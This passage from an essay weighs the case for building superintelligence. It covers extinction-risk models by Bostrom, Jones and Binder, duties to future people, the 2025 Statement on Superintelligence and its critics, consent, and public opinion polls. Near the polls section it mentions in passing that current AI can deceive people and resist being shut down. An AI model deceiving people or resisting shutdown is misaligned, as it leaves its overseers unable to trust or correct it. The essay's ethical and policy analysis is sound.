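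The ten million years are only a way to compare the two losses. If humanity faced a 0.1% risk of extinction every year, it would almost certainly die out long before such a delay ended. Almost all the harm from waiting comes from the dangers people face in the meantime, and Binder's model accounts for those dangers. The 33-year wait fits Bostrom's argument well, since it raises the chance of survival by five percentage points and postpones the great future only briefly.

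Bostrom also saw in 2003 that speed matters more on a person-affecting view, because people alive today might die before the great future arrives. His 2026 paper adopts that view and includes advice to hurry, but he had earlier argued for patience when possible people count too.

The size of the future also depends on the risks humanity faces after this century. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that high estimates of risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. If humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction every century forever, it will probably not last long whatever we do now. Eliminating this century's risk would give humanity one extra century on average. The future is astronomically valuable only if the risk will one day fall to almost nothing and stay there.

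This helps the case for superintelligence in one respect. A vaccine stockpile protects people from one kind of disaster for a while, but a superintelligence might end the whole period of danger. To do that, it would have to prevent every later disaster, including those that people might cause with the technologies it invented, and Binder's model simply assumes that it would.

### What more wealth is worth

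Economists have studied a related gamble, in which AI makes people much richer but might kill them all. Jones (2023) shows in *The A.I. Dilemma* that whether the gamble is worth taking depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Jones describes this with a number, γ. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth half as much to her. If γ is 2, it makes the dollar worth a quarter as much, and if γ is 3, an eighth.

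In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and society chooses how long to run it. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. That ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for more money. Society should stop when the ratio reaches ten, which is the 10% growth divided by the 1% risk. If γ is 1, this takes 40 years, in which time consumption rises 55-fold and humanity has a one-in-three chance of dying out. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should stop at a ratio of five. Americans are already above that, so they should never start.

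The difference arises because well-being has a ceiling when γ is greater than 1. On Jones's figures for γ = 2, an average American's well-being today is 6 and infinite wealth would raise it to 7. If the alternative were to stay at 6 forever, it would be worth risking everything for that last point as long as the chance of losing everything was below one in seven. But ordinary growth of 2% a year will bring people closer to the ceiling anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7%.

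In Jones's second model, the risk is a single event, like the journey over the mountain, and AI can also reduce deaths. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking. Halving mortality raises the average lifespan from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
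| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, longer lives matter far more than infinite wealth, because a lower death rate and a risk of extinction are both measured in lives. The benefit of a lower death rate therefore doesn't shrink as people get richer.

Protection from other threats to survival should also raise the acceptable AI risk. If AI removed a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, a rough calculation with Jones's formula suggests that the acceptable AI risk for γ = 2 and 10% growth would rise from about 5% to nearly 10%. This is a large increase, but much smaller than the one from halving mortality. Jones compares using the AI with never using it, and he accepts that waiting may be better while the risk is still falling. A risk below 10% would therefore not by itself justify launching now.

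In Jones's model, someone who gives more weight to later years accepts less risk of extinction from AI if it brings only wealth, but more if it also halves mortality. For infinite wealth alone, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if γ is 2. With halved mortality as well, it rises from 30% to 91%, partly because births continue at the same rate while people live longer, so the population grows faster. In a simpler example, Jones keeps births constant and doubles everyone's lifespan. A utilitarian would accept a 50% risk of extinction for this, because it doubles the number of people alive at any time.

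This result shows how strange it is to add up well-being in this way. Doubling the birth rate would also double the population, yet hardly anyone would accept a 50% chance of human extinction to achieve that. In Jones's models, as in Bostrom's, a certain loss of 10% of the population is no worse than a 10% chance of losing everybody. Jones notes that many people disagree and that their view could lower the acceptable risk.

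Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), starts from Covid, which had a death rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of a year's national income. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country produces per head in a year. Across ten million simulations with an AI risk of up to 2%, the best amount to spend on reducing it averaged 8.1% of national income a year. In a third of the simulations, the best amount was nothing, because the risk was tiny or spending would do little to reduce it.

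These figures, which give no weight to future generations, also bear on whether superintelligence is necessary. A 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes comes to about 1% over a decade, the same as Jones's central estimate for AI. He says his method applies to other existential risks, so it could justify very large spending on vaccines, arms control and checks on who orders synthetic DNA. If that spending halved the yearly risk, the best wait for superintelligence would grow from 33 to 46 years. Governments that have barely tried these safer measures can't yet claim that superintelligence is necessary.

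### People who may never exist

Most of the lives in *Astronomical Waste* belong to people who will exist only if humanity survives. It is hard to see how anyone could owe them a rescue. Unlike the child in the pond, who will suffer something terrible if nobody helps, a person who is never conceived is in no danger, because no one exists to be harmed.

Suppose Foot's jeep is carrying a couple to a fertility clinic, where they will conceive five children who would have happy lives. If they arrive late, those children will never exist. Hardly anyone would think that the driver may run over the man on the road to get there in time, and it would be odd even to say that stopping for him sacrifices five lives. So the chance to bring new people into existence seems to give a developer much less of an excuse for endangering existing people than the chance to save people from drowning would.

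People alive today have a claim to protection from pandemics and nuclear war. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, the expected toll is about 8 million of them a year, compared with the 62 million people who now die each year. For people alive today, preventing extinction would therefore be a smaller rescue than curing disease and ageing, though preventing disasters that kill only some people would add to it.

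A duty of rescue is harder to apply to people who do not exist yet, such as a woman who is born in 2150 and killed by an engineered virus in 2180. Chan and Harris's example of slow poison in a reservoir shows that we can wrong such people. But Bostrom points out that any act with large effects on the future changes which people are born, because it changes which sperm meets which egg. If someone launched a superintelligence in 2040, couples would meet and have children at different times, and by 2150 different people would be alive. The woman would never have been born, so the launch would not have saved her.

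We still may not ignore whoever will be alive in 2180. A town should build a sea wall if people living there in a century would otherwise drown, even though the wall will affect who those people are. The town has a duty to leave the place safe for whoever turns out to live there. That duty would apply just as much to a company thinking of building something that might kill them.

Extinction would be a terrible loss even if it wronged none of the people who might have lived. If everyone alive freely decided to have no children, many of us would think something of enormous value was about to disappear. The duty to prevent extinction looks more like a duty to protect a language or a great library, though on a far larger scale. It could be very important, but it is a duty of beneficence rather than rescue, and people can fulfil it in different ways. A historian who works to prevent nuclear war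 is doing her part and need not retrain as a programmer.

A utilitarian would reject these distinctions and count a possible life as fully as an actual one. This strengthens the case for building a safe superintelligence eventually, but it weakens the case for building a risky one soon, because a failed launch would prevent all the future lives that a successful one would protect. On the figures in Binder's model, someone who counts future people fully should oppose any launch until the AI risk is down to about 2%.

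### Is AI making other dangers better or worse?

All these calculations treat the yearly danger from other causes as fixed, but less powerful AI may already be changing it. Some changes should reduce the danger. Tools that predict the shapes of proteins can assist vaccine designers, and forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected faster vaccines to make natural pandemics less deadly. But several of them thought that creating a dangerous pathogen would be easier than defending against one.

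More recent forecasts are gloomier. According to Longterm Wiki, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought that AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. These figures are only forecasts, and an epidemic is far less severe than extinction. But if AI also multiplied the yearly risk of extinction by five, the best wait in the table would shrink from 33 years to two.

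Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of harm from AI. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on a similar scale. Even if governments and companies took practical precautions, the experts gave AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. This is not an estimate of the chance of mass death, because a purely financial disaster would also count.

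Reported losses from cybercrime rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to FBI figures cited by the Forecasting Research Institute. AI may not have caused all of that increase, since fraud was already growing. The institute's experts expect losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI advances slowly and $70 billion if it advances rapidly. Many of them blame faked voices and videos, and messages tailored to each victim. This is mostly theft, which doesn't threaten humanity's survival, but the same skills could help someone hack into a power station's systems.

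Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains why harm might arrive before the benefits. Many tasks depend on a chain of steps, and the slowest step holds up the rest. Even with an AI that writes superb software, a new drug still has to go through clinical trials before it can cure anyone. But an attacker needs to break only one link, for example by using that AI to hack into a virology laboratory. Princeton's summary of related work by Jones and Tonetti suggests that such bottlenecks could delay explosive growth by 75 years. Humanity might use that time to make AI safer, but it would also be exposed to AI-assisted hacking throughout.

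AI could raise or lower the risk of nuclear war. Software that reads satellite images might help inspectors check an arms treaty, or help a general find the missiles he would need to destroy in a surprise attack. A superintelligence that could stop every incoming missile would protect the country that owned it, but a rival that expected to lose its deterrent might start a nuclear war before the system was ready.

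The institute's forecasters also considered a smaller AI disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. The forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from AI errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. The institute asked about harms in this round and planned to ask about benefits in the next, so these answers don't show whether AI does more harm than good.

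If AI turns out to be raising the yearly danger, its developers could argue that superintelligence has become more urgent, since a higher yearly risk does shorten the calculated wait before building it. But some of the danger would come from their own earlier products, and governments could reduce that part by restricting those products. In June 2026 the United States barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, though only after the company had released them. Limiting who can use a system that helps design viruses would be much safer than launching a far more powerful one in the hope that it will protect us from the first.

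## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence: building only with public agreement

The calculations about ageing, pandemics and nuclear war estimate what superintelligence might do for people, but they leave out whether people agree to its being built. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in force until two conditions were met. Scientists would have to agree broadly that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the project would need "strong public buy-in".

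The signatories disagree about much else. They include the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, gives an early count of 32,214 signatories.

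Russell said the statement was not a ban in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That describes the condition about scientific consensus, but the condition about the public goes further. It would prohibit even a safe superintelligence if people did not want one. People might reasonably want a say because a safe one could still take most people's jobs and change how every country is run.

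### Critics, and what followed

The policy analyst Dean Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly. He thought that enforcing it would take a global body with almost unchecked power, which few of the signatories would want to vote for. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people were right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a good defence of making the demand, but someone eventually has to define the terms. The statement does not specify which public has to agree, how large a majority would count as strong, or who would ask. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI and signed the statement, wants "clear public consent" (Benanti, in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*), which sounds more demanding than the statement's "buy-in", since a company can win buy-in by advertising.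 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, remembers colleagues saying that they needed to sell the public on advanced AI or people would be angry and not let them build it.

Ball also said he would have kept quiet if the statement had called for never building superintelligence. He objected to waiting for proof of safety because he could not see how research would continue in the meantime. This is a real difficulty, since some of the evidence might come only from a finished system, which could already be dangerous.

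One of thezvi's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. Probably very few had. But a country could let a few thousand people drive cars, count the deaths and then pass speed limits, while nobody can run a small trial like that with a machine that might kill everyone.

Later campaigns have mostly asked for something different. Trade unions and religious groups endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in March, and Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a pledge led by popular video makers, calls for a worldwide slowdown through international agreements. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. The bill would keep superintelligence illegal even if scientists thought it safe and the public wanted it, unless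 a later Congress changed the law. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that some employees of AI companies support the bill but that it is unlikely to pass Congress.

In the same week, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and President Trump told the United Nations that he rejected any international scheme to govern it. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, asked every country for licences, legal liability and a halt to AI that improves itself, but did not include public agreement among his demands.

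### Patients and their neighbours

A patient's right to consent lets her refuse treatment, even if she will die without it. It also lets her accept a danger that the doctor would otherwise have no right to impose, so a dying woman may take an experimental drug that would be reckless to give to a healthy woman.

The American Right to Try Act of 2018 shows how far the second power extends. It lets a patient with a life-threatening illness take a drug that the FDA has not approved if she has run out of approved treatments, cannot join a trial and consents in writing. The drug must have completed a phase 1 trial, so a few people have already taken it. The law doesn't oblige manufacturers to supply the drug, and it protects them from lawsuits if they refuse.

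Supporters of superintelligence could say that we are all in this patient's position, because ageing will kill us and no approved treatment stops it. That description fits Edith, who is 85, much better than Tom, who is 25 and well. A phase 1 trial of a superintelligence would also be impossible if the danger could not be confined to a few volunteers. The greatest difference is that an experimental drug is given only to people who have consented to take it.

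Suppose the experimental treatment is a pig's kidney that might carry an unknown virus. The patient can accept the risk of infection for himself, but not for his wife, his nurses or the people next to him on the bus. If the virus had a 5% chance of killing the whole town, his consent would not help justify the operation, however ill he was.

Olle Häggström, who later complained that Bostrom ignores consent, gives a simpler example in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), written two months before the statement. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would say no, but the driver did at least ask, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives his products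 might one day endanger. Häggström admits that AI could do far more good than saving five minutes. Still, even if everyone in the taxi agreed to the jump, their consent would not cover the crew of the ship passing under the bridge.

### When everyone is exposed

Häggström concludes that the medical idea of consent does not suit projects that affect many people. He takes the main objection to requiring everyone's consent from Hansson. If each person has a veto, nobody can ever carry out such a project, and technical progress stops. Without a veto, some people face a danger they never accepted, and it would be misleading to call that informed consent.

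Sick people have an even stronger objection to the veto. A patient who refuses an operation bears the consequences herself, but if everyone had a veto over superintelligence, one healthy man could deny a cure to every cancer patient on Earth because of a one-in-a-billion risk, or hold out for a bribe. A veto seems much more reasonable when the risk is one in five. So whether a single refusal should be decisive depends partly on how dangerous the project is, but under a unanimity rule it is decisive however small the danger.

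Häggström still thinks companies need collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He says we have nothing like that at present. But a majority of voters can accept a danger only for themselves. If 60 of the 100 passengers on a ferry vote for a shortcut through the rocks, the other 40 have not agreed to the danger.

People who lose an ordinary vote usually accept the result because they can campaign to reverse it and because the law protects their lives whoever wins. Volunteers in a drug trial can also leave at any time. But nobody could reverse or withdraw from a launch that killed everyone, whereas voters who rejected a launch could reconsider it the next year. This is a good reason to require much more than a bare majority for a launch.

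Voters would also need to know how many times they would be taking the risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and gives his own as 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be below 50%.

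Many of the people at risk could not vote. Nearly a third of the world's population is under 18, and children have the most years to lose. Parents may accept dangerous surgery for a sick child, but not for a healthy one in order to help someone else. People who live under dictatorships have no meaningful vote either, and neither do people not yet born. The sick can vote, but they would usually lose. If a tenth of voters were dying and wanted to take a risk that the rest refused, they could fairly say that healthy people had voted on whether they should live. They deserve more than a vote in response, and the majority could help them by paying for safer research.

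A third possibility is to let legitimate governments decide. We do this with ambulances, which endanger pedestrians for the sake of patients. Legislators set the rules for how ambulances may drive, and voters can replace the legislators, so nobody asks each pedestrian. But the American government answers to only about 4% of the people a superintelligence would endanger. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Trump telling the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A president may think about his own country that way, but he isn't deciding for Rosa, whose country will get neither the system nor its cures.

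A critic of Bostrom objected that nobody should base a society's decisions on a view that counts only people who already exist. Bostrom replied that voters and governments usually decide on an even narrower basis, giving little weight to people who might live in future millennia and relatively little to people in other countries. The critic noted that governments plan many decades ahead on climate and nuclear waste, and Bostrom answered that they spend much less on these than on comforts for the present population. He is probably right about how governments behave. But if a government cares little about foreigners, that is a reason not to let it accept a risk of death on their behalf. An agreement among many governments would be better, though some of them would not represent their own people.

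The last option is to rely on what people would accept if they were well informed and thinking clearly. Doctors do this when they operate on an unconscious accident victim. They may presume that she would agree because they can't ask her and nearly everyone would say yes, but a card in her purse refusing a blood transfusion overrides the presumption. We can ask most of the people endangered by AI. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin also objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Even if I would have sold you my painting for £100 on Monday, you may not take it on Tuesday and leave the money. What I would have agreed to may show that a bargain is fair, as the ex ante test does for vaccines, but it does not give you my permission.

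Well-informed people would also disagree about the answer. As Bostrom's models showed, someone who cares less about her distant future should accept less risk, and caring less about it is not a mistake. Imagined consent is most useful for babies and future people, who can't tell us what they want. For everyone else, the best substitute for unanimous consent is probably a joint decision by many governments, made after a long public debate and only when the risk is very small.

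### What the polls asked

Governments have not held referendums on superintelligence, so both sides cite opinion polls. The most direct is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute published with its statement. Respondents read that "superhuman AI" would greatly exceed the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, that supporters expected enormous benefits, and that critics warned of extreme risks.

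Most polls ask about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports opinions on its pace. So does Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), which uses a survey by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. A Fox News poll asked voters to choose between a careful approach and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

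| Poll | Sample and dates | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% never, or only once it is controllable and safe; 16% through normal business or as fast as possible; 16% ambiguous |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, 17 to 23 February 2026 | Is AI advancing too quickly? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
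| AP-NORC (Labow) | 2,140 US adults, 24 to 28 September 2026 | Is AI in the US developing too fast? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Fox News | US voters | Careful or rapid development? | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |

The 64% in the first row includes 30% who said superhuman AI should never be developed. The other 34% or so would allow it once it was safe, so a majority might one day support building it. Tegmark claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 5% wanted development as quickly as possible, so Tegmark counted everybody else as an opponent of the race, including people who were unsure or content with business as usual.

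Bryson Gillette also found that 58% of respondents considered ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to build superhuman AI, while 66% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to. At least 24% therefore held both views, so wanting the cures did not imply accepting the danger. The 67% who expected the technology to arrive did not necessarily accept the danger either.

Among people who scored high on a quiz about what current AI can do, 72% opposed building superhuman AI under present conditions, compared with 49% of those who scored low. Better information might therefore not win people over, though the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so high scores may partly reflect existing worry about AI. People who called themselves advanced or expert users were more favourable than average.

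The AP-NORC poll did not ask about superintelligence. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Someone could hold that view and still want a controllable superintelligence soon. The day after the interviews ended, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). If the new name catches on, future polls may be harder to interpret, because people who say they are happy with superintelligence may mean the chatbots on their phones.

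There is much less evidence from other countries. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes growing concern in Britain. In *the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human life*, YouGov (2026) asked people there on 10 September whether that possibility was realistic. But their answers are predictions, and someone who thinks extinction unlikely may still refuse to risk it.

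Even a perfectly worded poll could never amount to consent. A patient who consents tells her own surgeon to go ahead with a particular operation, knowing that he will stop if she says no. Someone who answers a pollster instructs nobody, and her answer commits neither her nor the third of the sample who disagreed. Polls are better evidence that consent is missing than that it has been given. A company that endangers people needs their agreement, so critics need only show that it is missing, and these results make it very hard for any company to claim that Americans have agreed.

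### If people refuse

Suppose a swimmer sets out to save a drowning man, and he tells her clearly and soberly to leave him alone. She owed the rescue to him, so he can release her from it. Now suppose he wants to be saved, but the only boat belongs to a woman on the quay who won't lend it. The owner can't release the swimmer from a duty owed to the man. Her refusal still matters because she has a right to the boat, but his life outweighs that right, so the swimmer may take it. If the rescue also had a one-in-five chance of drowning the owner, her refusal would almost certainly be decisive.

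Most people could both benefit from superintelligence and be endangered by it. If Tom refuses, he gives up his own claim to its cures but keeps his right not to be endangered. He can't give up Edith's claim, so a public refusal would reduce the duty to rescue people without cancelling it. The remaining duty would still have to outweigh the rights of everyone who refused, and it is hard to see how it could if the risk of killing them all were in the double digits. If the risk were one in a billion, Tom's refusal would carry about as little weight as a pedestrian's objection to ambulances because one might hit him.

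Even then, a company would not be entitled to overrule him. An engineer may be certain that opening a sluice would save a town and put only a few farms at slight risk. If the flood will arrive in ten minutes and she can't reach anyone, she should open it. If the flood will arrive next spring, she has to go to the authorities, and she may not open the sluice secretly even if they decide wrongly. Building a superintelligence takes years, so a company has time to ask. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is a reason to ask early, but it doesn't excuse a company from asking.

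The public might refuse because it is mistaken about the risk. A doctor whose patient refuses an operation because of a false rumour should explain the facts and then accept her answer. The public's mistake would be worse in one way, since Edith might die of it. A legitimate government can sometimes act against public opinion for such a reason, as some have by imposing quarantines. A company with a product to sell has a much weaker case for doing so, because it may be the one that is mistaken.

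### If people agree

Agreement usually removes an objection without creating a duty. Under the right-to-try law, a dying patient's signature lets the manufacturer supply the drug but doesn't require it to. Similarly, if farmers let a mountain rescuer cross their fields to reach an injured walker, she is no longer trespassing. Her duty to go still depends on whether the walker needs her and she can reach him safely, as it did before the farmers agreed.

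Permission can still be decisive, as it is when a heart patient agrees to bypass surgery. If all 8.2 billion people accepted the risk of superintelligence, a developer could no longer refuse to build it on the grounds that doing so would wrong them. Whether he had a duty to build it would then depend on whether it would work, whether a safer alternative would be enough, and how much he would have to give up.

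A duty can also come from accepting a request. If voters chose to fund a public laboratory for superintelligence and its directors took the money, the directors would owe them the work. But that would be a duty to keep an agreement rather than a duty of rescue. It would end if the voters cancelled the project, even though people were still dying of the same diseases.
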